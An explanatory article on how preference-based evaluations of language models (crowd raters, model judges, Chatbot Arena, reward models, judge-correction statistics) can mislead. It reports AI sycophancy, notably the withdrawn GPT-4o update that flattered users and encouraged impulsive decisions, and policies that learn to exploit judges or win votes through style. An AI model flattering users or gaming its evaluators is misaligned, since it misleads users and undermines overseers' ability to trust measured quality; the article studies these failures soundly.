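A short blind comparison measures immediate preference. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score a pair of answers, and the median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than a minute and a half. At that pace, raters have little time to check a fact and cannot find out what happens to someone who acts on the answer.

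If immediate preference is the goal, the reply is largely correct. A human win rate can still be wrong because of chance or because the raters don't represent the users, but not because the raters overlooked something. Immediate preference is a reasonable goal for a joke or a vivid description, where the reader's reaction is most of what matters.

The reply is much weaker for factual questions and advice. A rater who picks a confident answer because it seems correct would probably choose differently after learning that it was wrong, so the choice was a mistake by the rater's own standard. Hired raters also bear none of the consequences of bad advice, so their choices are even weaker evidence of benefit.

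The reply also assumes there is one human preference to measure. Raters' preference for agreement on invalid moral claims ranged from −2.3 to +23.4 points across the three datasets. Differences in the prompts and responses must explain some of that range, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues also attribute it to who the raters were and what they had to judge.

Having raters check for specific errors before they score answers can change which model scores highest. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group score answers freely and another look for errors first. The first group gave Falcon 40B the highest average score, 3.79 out of 5 against 3.76 for MPT 30B. The second group put MPT first, 3.77 to 3.66, and MPT had made fewer errors of most kinds. Differences this small could be chance, but in almost all cases scores tracked each type of error more closely when raters had looked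 for errors first.

Considered preference is the most practical target for most factual requests, because researchers can approximate it by giving raters more time, sources or expert help. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of picking a winner, since people who disagree about the worst flaw may recognize each other's complaints as valid. Benefit is closer to what many designers want, but to measure it, researchers must follow users after they act on an answer and decide what counts as better off.

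### How a judge inherits the raters' errors

Researchers usually validate a model judge by its agreement with short human comparisons. This works well if the raters' errors are random, but if they are systematic, judges that make the same errors score higher.

Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs, raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one, and in the other 80 they prefer the better answer. A judge that always picks the better answer agrees with the raters 80% of the time. A second judge shares their bias toward confident answers and agrees with them on all but a random 10% of pairs. It passes validation more easily because its agreement is 90%, although it picks the better answer in only 74 of the 100 pairs.

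Researchers can build human raters' mistakes into a model judge when they adjust its prompt, or a correction to its scores, until the results match human votes. For instance, the main evidence for AlpacaEval's length correction was that it raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena. A judge that matched Arena's votes on invalid moral claims would favor responses that agree with people who are wrong.

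A judge's instructions alone can also make it favor sycophantic answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the judge's scores. After 1,000 steps, models trained with rubrics that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that suppressed them. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions, so the result shows the harm a badly chosen rubric can do rather than the effect of a typical one.

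A model judge that checks more carefully than the human raters will agree with them less as a result. This may have happened in Fan and colleagues' study, where GPT-5.4 penalized slides that couldn't be edited. Someone who had to revise the slides might agree with GPT-5.4. To find out, researchers would need to have people try editing the same slides and then judge them again.

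## Public leaderboards and live user feedback

Companies also collect preferences from the public, and can gather far more of them than any hired panel could provide. Chatbot Arena alone has collected millions of votes. With that many, chance explains little of the difference between two models, so the main question is what the votes measure.

### From votes to ratings

On the Chatbot Arena website, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 240,000 votes after the site's first months. The operators have since renamed the site LMArena and then Arena.

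The operators fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, with one strength for each language model. They do this because some models face stronger opponents than others, which would make raw win rates misleading. They then convert the strengths to a scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its opponent, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

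LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four terms to the regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each term is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, then normalized. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The γ coefficients measure each feature's effect on votes. The regression removes these effects from the models' scores, much as AlpacaEval's correction does for length.

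Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the other three coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer wins 56% of votes against an equally strong model, an advantage of about 43 points. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational, so style control may also remove some real quality, as AlpacaEval's correction may. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also adjusts for emojis and emotional tone. But neither version adjusts for agreement with the user, which Arena's voters favored even when the user's moral claim was invalid.

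### Testing reward models on the crowd

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used the site for one of the few direct tests of proxies against human votes collected after training. They had nine reward models each label 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of labels with DPO, then entered the nine copies and three models without this training on the site for six days. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

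| Reward model used in training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
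| Nemotron 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

The best of the nine reward models raised the score by 38 points, enough to win about 55% of votes against the starting model. The largest came last. Four produced no gain, although the researchers had chosen popular models that did well on RewardBench.

Frick and colleagues then asked which offline tests would have predicted these scores. The best predictor was pairwise accuracy, the share of 16,038 earlier Arena votes on which a reward model picked the same answer as the voter. Its correlation with the final scores was 0.77, or 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to each reward model's weakest prompt categories. Accuracy at telling correct answers from wrong ones also predicted the final scores, but less well. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final scores.

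A reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 existing language models had almost no correlation with the result of DPO training, though researchers often validate judges this way. A ranking averages over many answers, so mistakes on individual pairs can cancel out, whereas DPO learns from every pair. A judge can therefore rank existing models well and still be too inaccurate to train a new one.

Nine reward models is a small sample for such conclusions. The correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95, and it was the highest of many combinations of metric and prompt category. Picking the highest tends to exaggerate the correlation. The researchers trained one copy per reward model, so the intervals in the table leave out variation between training runs. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other base models, or to reinforcement learning methods that are more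 prone to overoptimization. Four of the researchers had worked on the Athene models that ranked first, though blind voting protects the scores from favoritism.

The study also can't detect errors that reward models share with Arena visitors, who supplied the votes for both the accuracy test and the final scores, as well as most of the training prompts. When Frick and colleagues applied style control to the final scores, their correlations with the human-vote metrics fell slightly, while those with the correctness metrics stayed the same. So some of what pairwise accuracy predicted was probably style.

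### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download. A version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the downloadable model didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes.

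LMArena published more than 2,000 of the matchups and said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's launch announcement had called it an "experimental chat version". The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both statements. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that the downloadable model ranked well behind the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google once LMArena had votes on it.

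The high score was misleading mainly because it came from a different model than the one people could download. The votes may have been sincere. The gap between the two versions suggests that tuning for votes can raise a model's ranking substantially, but it doesn't show whether the customized model's answers were less accurate or useful.

### Picking the best of many variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta tried. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March. A company could test several variants anonymously, see their scores and publish only the score of the one it released. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

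This is best-of-n with a company's variants in place of a model's responses, and it raises the published score even if every vote is honest. Suppose that 27 variants differ in three independent ways: the quality of their answers (variance 72, in squared Arena points), an appealing style that adds nothing to quality (72), and luck in which voters and prompts they get (25). The scores then have a standard deviation of √169, or 13 points. The highest of 27 normally distributed scores lies about two standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 26 points more than an average variant. Each source contributes in proportion to its variance:

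| Source of the gain | Points | After many fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers | 11 | Remains |
| Appealing style | 11 | Remains |
| Luck | 4 | Disappears |

Most of the public dispute was about how much private testing raises a model's score by luck. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that the size of the effect depended entirely on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own simulation, which used identical variants and real voting data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That figure is plausible because the highest of 50 scores lies about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, and a standard error of 5 points is typical of a model with a few thousand votes.

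Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped. Two identical models measured this imprecisely would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that could reflect luck, a real difference or both.

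Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates luck from true differences between variants and argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good answer if voters' preferences are the goal, but not otherwise. In the example, fresh votes will remove the 4 points due to luck but leave the 11 due to style, because new voters like the same things as the old ones.

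Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. In its first reply, Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison found the reply disappointing because it did not address the main complaint, that companies could choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

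Singh and colleagues were also concerned that companies with many entries collect more of the site's data. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a model judge scores Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would have changed.

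### The GPT-4o update

Live feedback can also mislead a company about its own product. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, which compared a small group of users given the new model with other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because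 the users who tried it had responded well.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first announcement of the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

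OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The training reward and the tests therefore relied partly on the same quick reactions, so a model that had learned to agree with users could also do better in the tests.

The user data failed as a proxy by OpenAI's own standard, because the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The expert testers' doubts were better evidence than the user data in this case, probably because the testers were judging the model against the Model Spec. But OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so one correct warning isn't enough to judge how reliable they are.

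OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early test phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

### Changes in 2026

Arena still lets companies test several unreleased variants and see the results privately, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. When a company releases a model after anonymous testing, the model's score stays "preliminary" until it receives enough fresh votes. A company that previews a model on the site before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. These rules guard against lucky scores and a repeat of the Llama 4 mismatch, but a company can still choose the variant whose style voters like best.

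Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several faults that the operators found in their own measures. In May 2026 they reported that voters in a new type of comparison favored the answer on the left, and also favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. They added a term for each bias to the regression.

Agent Arena, a leaderboard launched in June that scores models on how they carry out tasks for users, had two other faults. Its steerability score measured whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to earn credit, while one that got everything right the first time earned none. A score for recovering from failed computer commands had the same flaw. The operators rewrote both scores in September and October. A model judge now decides which commands failed, so its errors affect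 the recovery score.

In July, Arena also introduced a factuality ranking and AutoEvals, according to its *Product Changelog*. The factuality ranking adds a measure that may not favor the styles voters prefer. AutoEvals, by contrast, replaces human votes on a model with the outputs of a reward model trained on past votes. This is much faster, but it adds the reward model's errors to the voters'.

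### Failures that nobody reports

Public cases such as the GPT-4o update prove that a model can please users and still fail by its designers' standard. They don't show how often this happens, because a failure becomes public only if someone notices and reports it. If two failures are known, there may have been only two, or there may have been 40, of which people reported one in twenty.

The known failures are also unlikely to be typical. Anyone chatting with a model can notice extravagant flattery, and OpenAI recognized the problem after only a few days of use. If an update had instead made the model slightly more likely to give a confident wrong answer, many users would have rated those answers highly and never learned they were wrong. Estimating the failure rate would require checking a random sample of releases, including those with good ratings, with an evaluator that doesn't share the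 users' mistakes.

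## Correcting judge scores with a small set of human labels

Having people evaluate every version of a policy would cost too much, so researchers increasingly combine a few hundred human labels with thousands of cheap verdicts from a model judge. They use the labels to estimate how far the judge's average is from the human average, then correct for the difference. This works only if the judge's errors on the labeled outputs are representative of its errors on the outputs being evaluated.

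### Correcting by the judge's error rates

Suppose a judge compares a policy, A, with a fixed baseline, B, and prefers A in 58% of pairs. Human labels show that the judge picks A in 85% of the pairs where people prefer A, and picks B in 75% of the pairs where people prefer B. It therefore wrongly picks A in 25% of the pairs that people give to B. If w is the share of pairs in which people prefer A, then:

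judged win rate = 0.85w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.25 + 0.60w

Setting this to 0.58 gives w = 0.55, so the corrected win rate is 55%. If a is the judge's accuracy when people prefer A, and b its accuracy when they prefer B, the general formula is:

w = (judged win rate + b − 1) / J, where J = a + b − 1

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test. J is 1 for a judge that always matches people and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to theirs. Dividing by J also magnifies sampling error. With 2,000 judge verdicts and a separate random sample of 200 labeled pairs, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points for the judged win rate and about 5.0 for the corrected one, mostly because the judge's error rates are estimated from only 200 labels.

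Averaging the same 200 labels without a judge would give a standard error of 3.5 points. The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's accuracy, without using how often people chose A. It is more useful when the labeled pairs have a different mix of wins and losses from the pairs under evaluation, because the average of the labels would then be wrong.

A judge's accuracy can also vary with the kind of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in a maximum-likelihood estimate, and one version of the method lets those rates differ between groups of outputs.

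### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference averages the judge's verdicts over many pairs, then adds the average gap between people and the judge on a labeled sample. Count a verdict for A as 1 and a verdict for B as 0. With N pairs that only the judge has seen and n pairs that both have judged:

estimate = mean judge verdict on the N pairs + mean (human − judge) on the n pairs

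variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

Suppose the judge again prefers A in 58% of 2,000 pairs. In 200 labeled pairs, the person chose A and the judge chose B 17 times, and the reverse happened 23 times. The average difference between the person and the judge is (17 − 23)/200, or −3 points, so the corrected estimate of A's human win rate is 55%. Its standard error is 3.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 62%.

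If the labeled pairs are a random sample of the pairs under evaluation, the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. But its standard error is 3.3 points, barely better than the 3.5 from the human labels alone, so the 2,000 judge verdicts add about as much precision as 22 extra human labels would.

In the labeled sample, people chose A 80% of the time when the judge chose A, and 20% of the time when the judge chose B. Calibrating the judge first, by replacing its ones and zeros with 0.8 and 0.2, reduces the variance of the gaps between human labels and judge scores. This lowers the standard error to 2.9 points, which is what nearly 300 human labels would give on their own. More judge verdicts would add little, since even an unlimited number would only match the precision of about 310 human labels.

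### How many labels a judge can save

Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the share of human labels saved is at most about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.35.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no such correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than about half. For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge would also get 90 right. Whenever the judge has the wrong answer, it also misjudges the model's answer, so 10 of its verdicts are wrong. At best, it flags all 10 of the model's mistakes and 10 correct answers. Half of its flags are then false alarms, ρ² is 0.44, and the judge saves at most 44% of the labels. With more accurate models,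 this limit approaches one half.

The result matters most for the newest models, because no stronger model is available to judge them. Many small training experiments use a judge much more capable than the policy, which can reduce the number of human labels needed by more. In Dorner and colleagues' tests, the reduction was even smaller than the theoretical limit.

Disagreement between annotators also limits how many labels a judge can save, because even an ideal judge can't predict which annotator will see a pair. When each pair gets one label, ρ² can't exceed the correlation between two annotators' ratings of the same pair. That correlation was about 0.28 in the human study of DPO, so no judge could have saved more than about 28% of the labels in that study.

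### Labels from an earlier policy

Researchers often validate a judge once and then use it throughout training. Suppose they label the starting policy's outputs, and people prefer that policy to the baseline 45% of the time. With the error rates above, the judge's estimate is 52%, which is 7 points too high. Halfway through training, people prefer the policy 55% of the time and the judge's estimate is 58%, so the error has shrunk to 3 points.

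By the end of training, the policy has learned a style that the judge overrates. When people prefer the baseline, the judge now agrees only 65% of the time, down from 75%. The policy's win rate under the judge is still 58%, but the equation is now 0.58 = 0.35 + 0.50w, so its human win rate w is 46%, which means people now prefer the baseline more often than the policy.

| | Start | Middle | End |
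|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Corrected with the starting policy's error rates | 45% | 55% | 55% |
| Corrected with the starting policy's average gap | 45% | 51% | 51% |
| People's win rate | 45% | 55% | 46% |

Both corrections with old labels indicate that the policy improved and beats the baseline, when it actually got worse. Calibration on a starting policy therefore doesn't justify claims about an optimized one. Fresh labels on the final policy's outputs would show a gap of −12 points and yield the correct figure of 46%.

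The middle column shows an advantage of using error rates rather than the average gap. The judge's accuracy hadn't changed by then, so the old error rates still worked, but the average gap had changed only because the policy was winning more often. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) found the same difference with votes from Chatbot Arena. It varied the share of wins in the labeled sample from 30% to 70%, while the share in the pairs under evaluation stayed at about 51%. The error-rate correction remained nearly unbiased, but the paper's own calibration method was off by 14 points at both extremes.

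When the labeled sample matched the pairs under evaluation, their method gave much narrower 95% intervals than the error-rate correction (±1.5 points versus ±13.6). The judge's J was only about 0.41, and the error-rate correction also discarded information by reducing the judge's probabilities to wins and losses.

### Testing whether a calibration still holds

Landesberg and Narayan's method lets researchers test whether a correction fitted to old labels still works for a new policy. They fit a never-decreasing curve that converts the judge's score into the expected reference score. A more flexible version also uses the response's length. They take a small labeled sample from each new policy and test whether the average difference between the reference score and the converted score is zero. If it isn't, they advise recalibrating on that policy or not reporting a score for it.

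One test of this correction used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies: a Llama 3.3 70B model, a second run of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to give bad answers. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano. In all 50 repetitions, 95% intervals based on its raw scores missed the reference value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. With 5% of the prompts labeled, the method ordered pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time, at a cost of $4.05 instead of $55.

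The test passed three new policies and rejected the deliberately bad one, which the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge still ranked that policy last.

The reference scores came from GPT-5, so these results show that a cheap model's scores can be corrected to match an expensive model's. None of the policies had been trained against the judge, and deliberately bad answers are easier to detect than answers from a policy that has learned to get high scores from it.

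A small audit can also miss an important change. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. In the example above, the gap changed from −3 points in the middle of training to −12 at the end. Even if researchers knew the earlier gap exactly, they would detect this change only about 44% of the time with 100 labels and about 73% with 200. Scores on a continuous scale usually vary less than wins and losses, which makes the audit more sensitive. But a policy that passes may still have changed, so it is safer to correct the estimate with the new labels whether or not the audit finds a difference.

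The test also checks only the average, so a judge that overrates medical answers and underrates code by the same amount would pass. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking separate ranges of the judge's scores to catch errors that cancel out.

### When there is no single right label

These corrections treat each human label as the truth about a pair. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object that a rater may find more than one answer reasonable and choose one only because the form requires it. They distinguish this effect from carelessness and from real disagreement between raters, although ordinary forced-choice labels mix all three.

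Suppose people clearly prefer model A's answer in 30% of pairs and model B's in another 30%, and find either choice reasonable in the remaining 40%. When forced to choose in that 40%, they pick A 75% of the time, perhaps because its answers are longer. A's measured win rate is then 60%, even though people have no overall preference between the two models. Prediction-powered inference estimates this measured win rate, so it would also give 60%.

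Forced choices can also lead researchers to select the wrong judge. In the same example, one judge gets every clear pair right but picks B in 75% of the open ones. It agrees with people 75% of the time, assuming its choices in the open pairs are independent of theirs. Another judge gets 10% of the clear pairs wrong but always picks A in the open ones, and it agrees with people 84% of the time. The less accurate judge scores higher because its arbitrary choices in the open pairs match people's more often.

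Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge chosen using common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen using a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. They propose letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or adding an option such as "maybe". For win rates, this means letting raters declare a tie and reporting ties separately.

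### Good overall correlation, poor choices

A judge can be useful for estimating averages but poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses. But using the judge to pick one of the four responses gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

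Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. The overall correlation was higher mainly because some prompts got better answers than others from every model, and the judge's scores reflected this. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores, but they don't help anyone choose among responses to one prompt. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so it tied two thirds of the pairs.

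The experiment treated a score stored with each response in the released data as the truth. Landesberg doesn't state who or what assigned these scores. They may have come from GPT-5, because the prompts and policies closely match those in the earlier experiment with Narayan, where GPT-5 provided the reference scores. If so, the experiment largely compared GPT-5 with itself, since Landesberg also names GPT-5 as the judge. The finding therefore can't be read as a measurement against human preferences.

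A test on 512 mathematics problems is easier to interpret because it used an answer key. The correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and selection achieved 30% of the possible improvement. Judges differed widely on a shared sample of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts, where selection using Llama 3.3 70B achieved 19% of the possible improvement and selection using GPT-5.2 achieved 69%.

Calibration that only rescales a judge's scores can't fix this problem, because the same response still scores highest. Asking the judge to compare responses directly raised the improvement from 21% to 61% of the maximum with two candidates, but lowered it from 26% to 12% in a smaller test with four candidates and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

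When two policies answer the same prompts, differences between prompts cancel out of the comparison, so the number of human labels a judge can save depends on the correlation within prompts. A correlation of 0.47 suggests a saving of up to 22%, but 0.27 allows only about 7%.

Landesberg ran no training experiments. Preference training also uses differences between responses to the same prompt, and Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in ranking whole models barely predicted the quality of the policies trained with it.

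### A protocol for training experiments

Before they collect any labels, researchers should state their target, such as users' immediate or considered preference, and decide how to count ties.

Researchers then need fresh human labels at several points in training, such as the start, the point where the judge's score levels off, and the end. They should choose these points in advance. If they instead use human labels to pick the best checkpoint, they need new labels to measure its win rate, because its high win rate on the first set will be partly due to chance.

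The labeled pairs should be a random sample, or each pair should have a known chance of selection that the analysis accounts for. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) uses this idea to check whether an updated model is worse than the old one. It collects labels only where the two models' outputs disagree. A judge can direct more labels to suspicious cases, as long as every disagreement keeps some minimum chance of selection. With that minimum, a biased or outdated judge wastes labels but doesn't invalidate the result. The method saves fewer labels on long free-form answers, because two models rarely give the same one.

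The judge should be unrelated to the training reward. Fresh labels can correct any judge's average error, but a judge that the policy has learned to exploit provides little information. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the judge's J fell from 0.31 to 0.05 as it accepted more wrong answers, so the factor by which an error-rate correction would multiply sampling error rose from about 3 to about 20. Landesberg and Narayan also found that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs even after calibration. For the same reason, the final human raters should not be the people whose preferences trained the policy.

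The reported interval should include variation between training runs. Suppose that retraining changes a policy's win rate by a standard deviation of 4 points, and that 200 labels and a calibrated judge measure each run with a standard error of 2.9 points. A result from one run has a standard error of about 4.9 points, compared with 2.9 from measurement error alone. Averaging five runs with 200 labels each reduces it to about 2.2. The 95% interval still extends about 6 points on either side of the average, because five results give only a rough estimate of how much runs vary.

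With more labels, the corrected win rate approaches the win rate the human panel would give, not the true reward. If the panel's preference for confident answers inflates a policy's win rate by 8 points, even a perfect correction will reproduce the full 8-point error. Researchers can look for such errors by giving the panel some prompts with known answers and counting how often the raters prefer a wrong answer to a right one.
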